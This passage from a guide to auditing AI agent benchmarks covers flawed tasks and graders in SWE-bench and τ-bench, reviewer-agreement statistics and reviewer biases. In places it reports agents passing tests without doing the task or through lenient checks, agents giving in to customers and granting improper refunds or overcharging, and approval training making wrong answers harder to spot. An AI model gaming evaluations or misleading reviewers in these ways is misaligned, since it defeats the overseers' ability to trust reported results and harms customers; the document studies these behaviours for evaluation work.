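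Reviewers need to find benchmark defects like this before they assign failure categories. Otherwise they will record mistakes the model never made and overlook some real ones.

### What to check

A reviewer can start by asking whether the agent could have solved the task from the information it had. An agent normally sees the instructions but not the tests. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats any gap between the two as a fault in the task, even if the agent's work was also flawed. An incomplete solution counts against the agent only if the instructions asked for the missing part. Other tasks are impossible for simpler reasons. One asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. If the reviewer is still unsure, a person can attempt the task. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test,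 a person completed selected tasks that every model had failed.

The next thing to check is the reference answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a coding benchmark, describes a project in which the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same as "is one of". The benchmark copied its tests from that version of the project, so an agent that writes the operator correctly will fail.

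Sometimes the reference answer is only one of several reasonable ones. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The airline's policy mentions compensation certificates "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents usually took this to mean that a customer who changes nothing gets no certificate. In two tasks, the reference answer was based on a more lenient reading, and only 1 of 24 runs passed. Cao calls this a loophole and uses "conflict" for cases where no reading of the policy supports the reference answer. Loopholes require a clearer policy or a grader that accepts more than one outcome, while conflicts require a new reference answer. Kirgis and colleagues found three similar certificate tasks in the original τ-bench but classed them as contradicting the policy, so people can agree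 that a task is flawed and still disagree about the reason.

A model can also fail because the test's tools are broken or missing. One tool in the original τ-bench was supposed to upgrade a customer's cabin but changed only the price. In a cybersecurity test that Kirgis and colleagues describe, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

A grader may also reject a valid answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two. Automated judges make similar mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) tested the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, on 500 tasks. The judge rejected a correct answer that had merely been reworded on 47 tasks, and changed its verdict when given the same input again on 72.

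If a run passed, the reviewer should check whether the agent did the task, because reviewers have found runs that reached the right answer without doing it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that this problem may grow as models become more capable, and encourages evaluators to look for it in transcripts. Auditors can also test the grader by giving it a run in which the agent did nothing. Such a run would pass the comparison of database states on 24 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks examined in *Veritas*. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request, because a refusal leaves the database unchanged.

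### How often a fail is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, asked such questions about 150 failed runs from five tests of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They sampled across agents and benchmarks instead of looking for suspicious cases. In 16 runs, the grader had rejected a valid result, and in 7 the task was broken. Together, these were 15.3% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. The available evidence was too unclear to classify another 5 runs. Reviewers need an "unclear" verdict for such cases so that they don't have to guess.

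Even human reviewers disagreed about whether the model or the test had failed. Two groups independently read the same 104 runs, which included every case where two automated judges had disagreed. One group considered 20.2% of the grader's fails wrong, and the other 13.5%. Access to screenshots also affected the judgement. With them, one automated judge found 14 valid results that the grader had rejected, but it found only 8 without them.

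### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model sees the description of an issue and the code before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote for their own purposes. Before releasing the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and dropped those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

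OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
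|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

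The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard to pass, and unfair tests make a problem hard to pass. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, so few of them are likely to have tests that reject most correct solutions. But some may have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failed problems would not find.

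An earlier estimate was much lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, read 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Both samples were of hard problems, but Brand and Denain found flaws in 35% of theirs, compared with 59.4% of OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem, which gave more chances to spot a fault than the original three-person screening, which had missed all 82 of the flawed problems OpenAI found.

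The audit can also be reconciled with METR's finding, described earlier, that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was correct, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair. A model that writes a bad patch for a problem with unfair tests still deserves to fail. The number of flawed problems is therefore not the same as the number of wrong scores, which someone still has to find by reading the runs.

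Passes on flawed problems also need checking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's visible reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI saw this as a sign that the model had learned about the solution in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

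### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before consulting the automated analysis.

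The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of tasks, this was the main flaw the engineers named most often, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so any defects there are missing from both counts. Reading only flagged tasks may, however, have led the engineers to expect faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* instead audited a random sample of 100 problems. The most common flaws were stated requirements that no test checked and tests that hardly checked the required behaviour. Both make it easier to pass without doing the whole task. One person did this audit with help from the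 model Claude, but it suggests that a search based on failed runs could miss many lenient tests.

Models can sometimes pass a broken task. If lenient tests were the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 25% of the tasks had other flaws, mostly ones that can make a correct solution fail. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 75% without those other flaws, so they must have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. They may have guessed what the tests required or known it from training, or the flaw may have ruled out only some correct solutions.

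### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, using runs from 13 models. They found faults in 25 of the tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer contradicts the policy | 9 | It includes a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
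| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The reservation and the flight database give different dates |

The study measured reliable success, meaning the chance that an agent completes a task in all of five attempts. Averaged over the models, this was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the researchers removed the flawed ones. Each group makes up half of the benchmark, so reliable success on the flawed tasks, *x*, follows from

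0.5 × 40.0% + 0.5 × *x* = 20.8%

which gives *x* = 1.6%. The agents almost never completed a flawed task five times in a row.

Agents may still have passed the flawed tasks fairly often in single attempts. An agent that succeeds 44% of the time on a task has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The average success rate for single attempts on the flawed tasks could therefore be anywhere from 1.6% to about 44%. It would be 1.6% if a few agents always passed certain tasks and the rest always failed, and about 44% if every agent had the same chance on every task.

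The evidence that the tasks were flawed has to come from the fault reviewers identified in each one, not from the doubling of the score alone. Removing any 25 tasks on which reliable success was close to zero would have nearly doubled the average, even if those tasks had been fair but very hard.

How the researchers looked for faults also affects the estimate. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. They wrote a rubric from what they found, had two automated judges apply it, and then checked every task by hand. This is a good way to find tasks that agents fail unfairly, but the rubric excludes any run that passed, so it can't find tasks that agents pass unfairly. If some of those remain among the 25 "clean" tasks, the 40.0% is too high.

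The 40% reliable success rate on the clean set would also be too high if Kirgis and colleagues had removed tasks that were hard but fair. Researchers at Amazon independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. If the 5 tasks that only Kirgis and colleagues flagged were fair, restoring them would lower the rate to about 33–35%. That is still well above 20.8%, so the main finding doesn't depend on those 5 tasks. The 4 tasks that only the Amazon team flagged are still in the clean set.

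Defective tests can lower scores without changing how models rank. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied a coding benchmark in which 25 of 98 tasks had tests that relied on names or file paths missing from the description. Affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar unaffected parts. The ranking of the agents still held when Ding removed the affected tests.

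Defects matter more for comparisons when they affect some models more than others. Cao found loopholes in seven of τ²-bench's airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, but raised the rates of two other models by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The size of this change is uncertain because each model had only 28 runs on the seven tasks. A team that removes flawed tasks can show the effect by reporting scores with and without them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should report both scores and publish its audit results.

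### Passes that hide failures

Even a fair test usually checks only part of what users need. METR's finding, mentioned earlier, that maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing AI patches shows how much this can matter. The maintainers weren't told whether a patch came from a person or a model. To adjust for how often they rejected human patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

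METR also applied a lower standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. The result therefore doesn't depend only on maintainers being fussy about finishing touches.

A patch with poor style may fix the issue, which is all the benchmark asked, and still be unsuitable for the project, so the study doesn't show that half of the passes were scoring errors. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. But it would be a mistake to treat the test score as the share of issues a model could resolve without further help.

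Kirgis and colleagues organise such problems by the conclusions people draw from a score. They call the first row of the table below internal validity, the second external validity and the third safety evaluation.

| Conclusion drawn | What can make it wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the agent's ability | Agents get answers without doing the task; missing tools, grading errors or refusals lower the score | A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of one model's performance on a set of software tasks |
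| The ability will be useful in practice | Time or token limits, recurring obstacles, or poor quality that the test ignores | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs hold agents back on websites |
| The agent is safe to deploy | Costly actions, broken rules or dangerous reasoning | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

The airline tasks show why all three matter. After removing the flawed tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. An automated judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar rates of reliable success, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them by score alone could pick the model that gives in far more often.

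Kirgis and colleagues argue that results aren't all that matters when an agent succeeds by an unexpected route, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. A success that depends on a quirk of the test may disappear when the setting changes. Reading the run is one way to find out whether a success depends on one.

### Would better benchmarks make reading unnecessary?

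Many of the defects above are ordinary mistakes, such as wrong dates, missing names or broken tools, so it is reasonable to argue that developers should fix their benchmarks instead of asking reviewers to read transcripts. But Kirgis and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut.

The coding benchmarks support their view. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix an earlier benchmark, and three engineers reviewed every problem. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified. Both turned out to have many defects. Repairs can also introduce new problems. Cao reports that τ³-bench, the next version of τ²-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy unchanged. One clause of the policy is unclear about whether a customer with a basic economy ticket may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. Under the revised tasks, one customer may do this and another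 may not.

More careful design leaves fewer defects for reviewers to find later. Before releasing *τ-Emotion-Bench*, its developers reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. But this kind of review also requires people to read the tasks, and it happens before anyone has seen how new agents will behave. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that a single review isn't enough over a benchmark's lifetime, because tests may still reject correct solutions and models may learn the answers in training. Even repeated audits can miss defects if they cover only one system. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which corrected a data-engineering benchmark by examining one agent's failures, acknowledges that other agents might fail on different tasks and expose further faults.

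Reading transcripts also costs money that a team with a fixed budget could spend on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that closely reading a few transcripts is worth more than additional runs, though they don't measure this. Their argument is strong for benchmark defects. Running the airline's refund task another hundred times would give a more precise pass rate, but the task's expected outcome would still be a refund that the policy forbids.

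## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two groups can read the same transcripts and reach different counts, as happened with the failed computer-use runs described earlier. Auditors therefore have two or more reviewers label the same transcripts independently and measure how often they agree. If agreement is poor, the definitions may be vague, a reviewer may be careless, or the question may have more than one defensible answer.

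Good agreement shows that a label is repeatable, not that it is correct. Suppose two of the invented airline's reviewers work from an outdated policy that allowed refunds for seven days. Each time the assistant correctly refuses a refund on the third day, both will record a failure, so they will agree but be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement. Reviewers could consistently apply a rule that counts every apology as a failure, but the airline would learn very little.

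### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which two reviewers give the same label. Some of it is luck. Two people who each label half the cases as failures at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if the two reviewers' labels were unrelated but each reviewer used each label at the same rate as in the observed data. Kappa is the reviewers' improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement.

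*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) has a table for calculating agreement between reviewers. The model Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages judged the same 142 wrong answers to maths problems. They decided whether each was a case of "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it.

| | People: collapse | People: not collapse | Total |
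|---|---|---|---|
| Model: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Model: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 cases, or 50.7%. The model used the label in 66.2% of cases and the people in 36.6%. If their labels were unrelated, both would say "collapse" in 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of cases and both would say "not collapse" in 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%. Before rounding, these add up to an expected agreement of 45.7%. Kappa is then

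(0.5070 − 0.4566) / (1 − 0.4566) = 0.093

so the two achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.23, which means they may have done no better than chance at all.

Researchers often attach words such as "moderate" or "substantial" to ranges of kappa. These ranges are only a convention, and the same number of disagreements can produce kappa values in very different ranges depending on how common the category is.

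### Rare categories

Suppose two reviewers check 100 conversations with an airline's assistant for cases where it claimed an action it had not taken. Both mark the same 2 conversations, each marks 4 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of the conversations. But each marks only 6% of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7%, and kappa is 0.29. If the category were common, with 46 conversations marked by both and 46 by neither, the same eight disagreements would give a kappa of 0.84.

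The low figure reflects a real problem, although some researchers call this result a paradox. The two reviewers marked ten conversations between them, but both marked only two of the ten. An audit that counts this failure depends on those ten conversations. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65.

If one reviewer gives every conversation the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero however often the reviewers agree. This happened in some of the samples for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. Readers can't tell from the zero whether the reviewer was inattentive or every case deserved the same label.

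### When to use AC1 or alpha

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For a yes-or-no label, expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate at which the reviewers say yes. For the rare airline category, that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.3%, compared with 88.7% for kappa, and AC1 is 0.91.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) concludes that AC1 would always be appropriate to use. In its example, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether each had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84.2% of the trials, but kappa was 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881.

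Their published counts make the low kappa look more reasonable. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. All three agreed on 48 of the 57 trials, so those two must have chosen it for the same trial only once. Kappa is low because the evaluators almost never agreed on which trials had randomised communities. They did agree that most trials had randomised individuals, which explains the high AC1.

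*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that AC1 can also be high when there is no real agreement. If two airline reviewers each marked 6% of conversations at random, they would agree on about 88.7% and have an AC1 of about 0.87. The actual reviewers' AC1 of 0.91 is barely higher. AC1 is most useful when agreeing that something is absent matters as much as agreeing that it is present, as when engineers check an aircraft for defects. It is a poor choice for an audit meant to find rare failures.

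Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is the better choice when there are more than two reviewers, when some have not labelled every case, or when labels have an order. With severity ratings, for example, auditors can treat "minor" versus "critical" as a larger disagreement than "minor" versus "major".

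For two reviewers and unordered labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close when both reviewers use each label at the same rate. They can differ otherwise, though James describes them as equivalent. Alpha calculates the agreement expected by chance from the reviewers' pooled label rates, while kappa uses each reviewer's own rates, which gives a lower figure when those rates differ.

| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
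|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty's collapse labels | 50.7% | 0.093 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Common airline category | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Rare airline category | 92% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Rare category, random labels | 88.7% | 0 | about 0 | 0.87 |

Because the results can differ this much, Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance. They also recommend reporting raw agreement, how often reviewers used each label, and at least one alternative measure.

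Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a transcript can have several labels. In one of Menzner and Leidner's examples, three annotators labelled a news sentence using a list of 31 types of bias. One chose two types that neither of the others chose, yet average agreement was 89% because all three left most of the list unmarked. A taxonomy with more unused categories would produce an even higher figure. Reporting agreement separately for each category prevents unused categories from inflating the result.

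### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Beesetty originally wanted to find out which reasoning failures were most common in twelve models answering school maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5, the "inspector", checked 2,316 of their outputs. For each failure category, it either quoted evidence from the output or answered "none". Besides collapse, the categories included reasoning drift, in which the early steps are correct but a later error spreads through the rest of the solution. A program then went through the categories in order, starting with collapse, and labelled each failure with the first one for which the inspector had found evidence. By this count, collapse was the most common failure in every model.

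This result depended heavily on the order of the tests. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. Testing drift first made drift the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share ranged from 26.4%, counting only failures with evidence of collapse alone, to 76.4%, counting every failure with any evidence of collapse. Beesetty withdrew the ranking. Anyone whose audit assigns one label per failure can check for this by reversing the order of the tests and counting again.

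Beesetty then tested whether other raters would find collapse in the same outputs. Native speakers, one per language, judged 179 outputs without seeing the inspector's verdicts or the category's name. They said whether each answer was right and whether each wrong one matched a plain-language description of collapse. Two other models judged the same outputs.

| Rater compared with the inspector | Kappa: is the answer right? | Kappa: is it collapse? |
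|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

The people and the inspector disagreed in only four cases about whether the answer was right, and in all four the text had been cut off. They could evidently read and understand the outputs, so their disagreement about collapse had another cause.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in fact-checking. Two annotators gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 claims. They both said there was not enough evidence to decide 215 of the claims, but agreed on the kind of gap in only 54.9% of those (kappa = 0.363). Agreement on the reason for a verdict therefore needs to be measured separately, even when agreement on the verdict is high.

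To check whether the low kappa for collapse arose because the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the 142 wrong answers. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two sets of human labels had a kappa of 0.659 (95% confidence interval 0.514 to 0.785), while neither set had a kappa above 0.094 with the inspector. Excluding the unclear cases may overstate the agreement between the human reviewers, but counting them all as collapse would still give a kappa of 0.467, far above their agreement with the inspector.

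Most of the gap came from the inspector's instructions. Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions the people had received. On the 106 cases where it and both people gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the people.

The two sets of instructions had differed in four ways. The inspector's definition covered details a model had "noticed or invented", while the people's definition covered only noticed ones. The inspector also had to look for evidence of every category, received no example, and had to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four together, so it doesn't show which one mattered most.

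The original disagreements also mostly ran in one direction, with the inspector reporting collapse in 66.2% of cases, 1.81 times as often as the people did. Beesetty split the results by language and found that Bengali, Swahili and Telugu accounted for essentially all of the gap. Bengali and Telugu appeared only in a set built from two problems. The inspector reported collapse 4.18 times as often as the people did in that set, compared with 1.17 times as often elsewhere.

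Beesetty read the two problems and found that the cause was partly a benchmark defect. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer of 89% includes Ibrahim's 702 puppies in a total of 801 spotted puppies out of 900. In the translations, only the other 99 have spots, so the answer should be 11%.

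The inspector reported collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese cases, while the two sets of human reviewers reported it in 4 and 8. One reviewer, who hadn't heard of the defect, noted that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned". An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the defect because the numbers were all correct.

Removing this set of problems brought the overall rates of reported collapse much closer together but raised kappa only from 0.093 to 0.180. The defect therefore explains much of the gap between the inspector's rate and the people's, but little of their disagreement about which cases were collapse. The gap also depended on which languages the reviewers covered. When Beesetty had labels for only six languages, the two rates were almost the same, because the first labels to arrive were for languages in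 which the models did best.

The study examines a single category, and its thousands of records come from only eight school maths problems with different numbers filled in. Each round had one reviewer per language, so the data can't show whether differences between languages come from how strict the reviewers were or from how the models fail. Beesetty personally reviewed the Telugu outputs in the first round. Both rounds used the same worked example, which may have led reviewers to the same narrow reading of the definition. Disagreements on individual cases can partly cancel out in the totals, so they may not change comparisons between models, but the sample was too small to test this.

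### Calibration and adjudication

Reviewers can often improve their agreement by discussing where they differ. In a calibration round, they label a few cases independently, compare their labels, clarify the definitions, and then label more cases independently.

Tan and colleagues did this with two annotators who were studying why small models had chosen a wrong word. The annotators recorded whether the researchers' tracing method had revealed an explanation and, if so, what type it was. These are their results on coding tasks:

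| Label | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the method revealed an explanation | 47.4% of 19 cases | 88.2% of 34 cases |
| Type of explanation | 58.3% of 12 cases | 83.3% of 24 cases |

The 19 and 34 cases add up to the number of coding failures in the study, so the second group was probably new. If so, the annotators had learned to apply the definitions to new cases and weren't just remembering answers they had discussed.

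The size of the improvement is uncertain because these are raw percentages from small samples, and the 95% confidence intervals for the type of explanation overlap (32–81% before and 64–93% after). Agreement on the first label was 71.4% for instruction-following tasks and 50.0% for maths before the discussion, but Tan and colleagues didn't measure either again afterwards.

Rewriting the guidelines doesn't always raise agreement. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators marked the outcomes reported in abstracts of medical trials. Their average kappa was 0.748 with the first guideline and 0.738 with a revised one. But the two sets of abstracts came from different collections, so the second may have been harder.

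Auditors should report agreement both before and after reviewers discuss their labels. The earlier figure is a better guide to how closely new reviewers could agree using only the written definitions. The later figure applies to reviewers who have talked through difficult cases together, like the experts behind MAST's kappa of 0.88. Adjudicated labels can't be used to measure agreement because the reviewers have already settled their differences.

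If reviewers never label independently, nobody can calculate their agreement. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), for example, two nurses and two neurologists labelled patients' records together.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) took more care to keep reviewers independent. It randomly assigned each patient to two reviewers, balanced how often each pair worked together, and stored each reviewer's answers separately. Reviewers could not see one another's answers or anything a model had written, and they could abstain when the records didn't clearly support an answer.

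After recording their labels independently, reviewers can adjudicate each disagreement by discussing it until they reach a joint decision or by asking a third person to decide. In the airline audit, each reviewer could start by pointing to the transcript step and policy rule that support their label. If one reviewer overlooked a tool result, correcting that label is enough. If both saw the same evidence but understood the category differently, they need to clarify the definition and recheck earlier cases. Keeping the original labels alongside the final one lets others see which decisions were contested.

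### One trusted expert or several reviewers

Having two people label everything doubles the reading time, and Husain and Shankar think most small and medium-sized companies don't need it. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), they recommend appointing one expert in the product's subject, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator". Others can contribute, but the expert sets the standard, which avoids conflicting labels and long debates. They suggest that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, the product's scope may be too broad. But they say larger organisations that work across several fields or cultures may need several reviewers and a measure of their agreement.

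One person's labels can't show whether anyone else would apply the categories the same way. In Beesetty's study, the first set of human labels showed that something was wrong, but only a second set showed that the problem was the inspector and not the category. A single expert can check their own consistency by relabeling some transcripts a few weeks later, but this doesn't test whether other people understand the definitions.

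Whether to add a second reviewer depends on who will use the labels. If the airline's policy expert wants to decide what to fix next week, the expert's own standard is what matters, and having a second reviewer label every conversation would only slow the work down. If the airline wants to publish a failure rate, compare two suppliers or give the definitions to an automated judge, it needs evidence that others can reproduce the labels.

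The expert can still make the final decisions while a second person independently labels a random sample. With 100 conversations, half of them failures, a kappa of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. That is precise enough to detect a badly defined category, but not a small improvement. For a rare failure, 100 random conversations would contain too few examples, so the team would need to add suspected cases. Because kappa depends on how common the failure is, the result from such a sample wouldn't apply to all of the airline's conversations.

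### Disagreement as noise or information

Adjudication normally assumes that each case has one right label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is often untrue when people judge language. Plank defines human label variation as plausible differences between people's labels, which can arise because a case is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people hold different views, or several answers are correct. For example, if someone asks whether everything is OK and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", readers could reasonably take it as a yes or a no. The definition excludes errors caused by lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold.

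Plank describes two approaches to such cases. Some researchers resolve the variation, usually by majority vote or by discarding contested cases. Others keep the individual labels and use them to train or evaluate models. Plank supports the second approach and asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data.

Majority voting can also lose information in an audit. Suppose five reviewers read 100 airline conversations, and in each one, three of them find the assistant rude. By majority vote, the assistant was rude in all 100 conversations, even though 40% of the individual judgements were that it was not.

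The main objection to keeping every label is that some disagreement is error, so the mistakes are kept too. Plank accepts that separating error from genuine variation is an unsolved problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites work on both sides and does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) offers a compromise by placing tasks on a spectrum of subjectivity. Disagreement usually points to a mistake or unclear instructions when a question has a factual answer, but it is worth recording and studying when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

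When reviewers disagree on subjective questions, they often seem to have genuinely different judgments. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated models' answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. These figures are of little use for questions such as whether an airline charged the agreed price, where error probably accounts for a much larger share of disagreement.

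*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right label to be from how consistently they express that belief. An audit team can check which one causes a disagreement by having reviewers label the same cases again later, without seeing their earlier labels. Reviewers who repeat their own labels but differ from each other probably interpret the cases differently. If they often change their own labels, carelessness or uncertainty is the more likely cause.

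Reviewers should be able to agree on one label for most of the airline's failures, because they can check facts such as whether the booking system charged $75. Whether a reply was rude is a matter of judgment, so the audit can report that three of five reviewers objected to it. But the airline still needs a single standard for how its assistant speaks to customers. If reviewers remain split three to two, someone has to set that standard before a developer can fix the assistant's tone.

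## How reviewers themselves go wrong

Reviewers often have similar habits, knowledge and working conditions, so the same thing can mislead all of them. They will then agree on the wrong labels, and their kappa will look acceptable. Researchers expose such mistakes by comparing reviewers' labels with an answer obtained another way, or by changing one feature of the task to see whether the labels change.

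### Confident wording

Reviewers usually have to look something up to find a factual error, and a sentence that sounds certain gives them little reason to. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone changes what reviewers report. Five models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs to estimate the true error rates.

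In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for authoritative outputs and smaller for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than outputs written with no instruction about tone, but the crowd workers reported more errors in the cautious outputs. Measuring agreement between annotators would not have revealed the problem. In a companion experiment with the same error types, agreement on factual errors, measured by AC1, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good.

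Training models on human approval can make their wrong answers harder for people to spot, because it rewards whatever convinces a reviewer.

Length may add to the effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants exchanged messages with either a language model or a human adviser. The model's messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters against 56, and participants rated the model as more persuasive and more reliable. The advisers also differed in other ways, so the ratings can't be attributed to length alone.

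### Mostly correct outputs

Reviewers may also pass an output because most of it is right. A summary normally counts as faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but most data sets contain a single human verdict on the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to judge each sentence separately in four such data sets. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the rule that every sentence must be supported.

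The researchers then looked for summaries that people had passed even though all five models objected to at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the data set. An annotator rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

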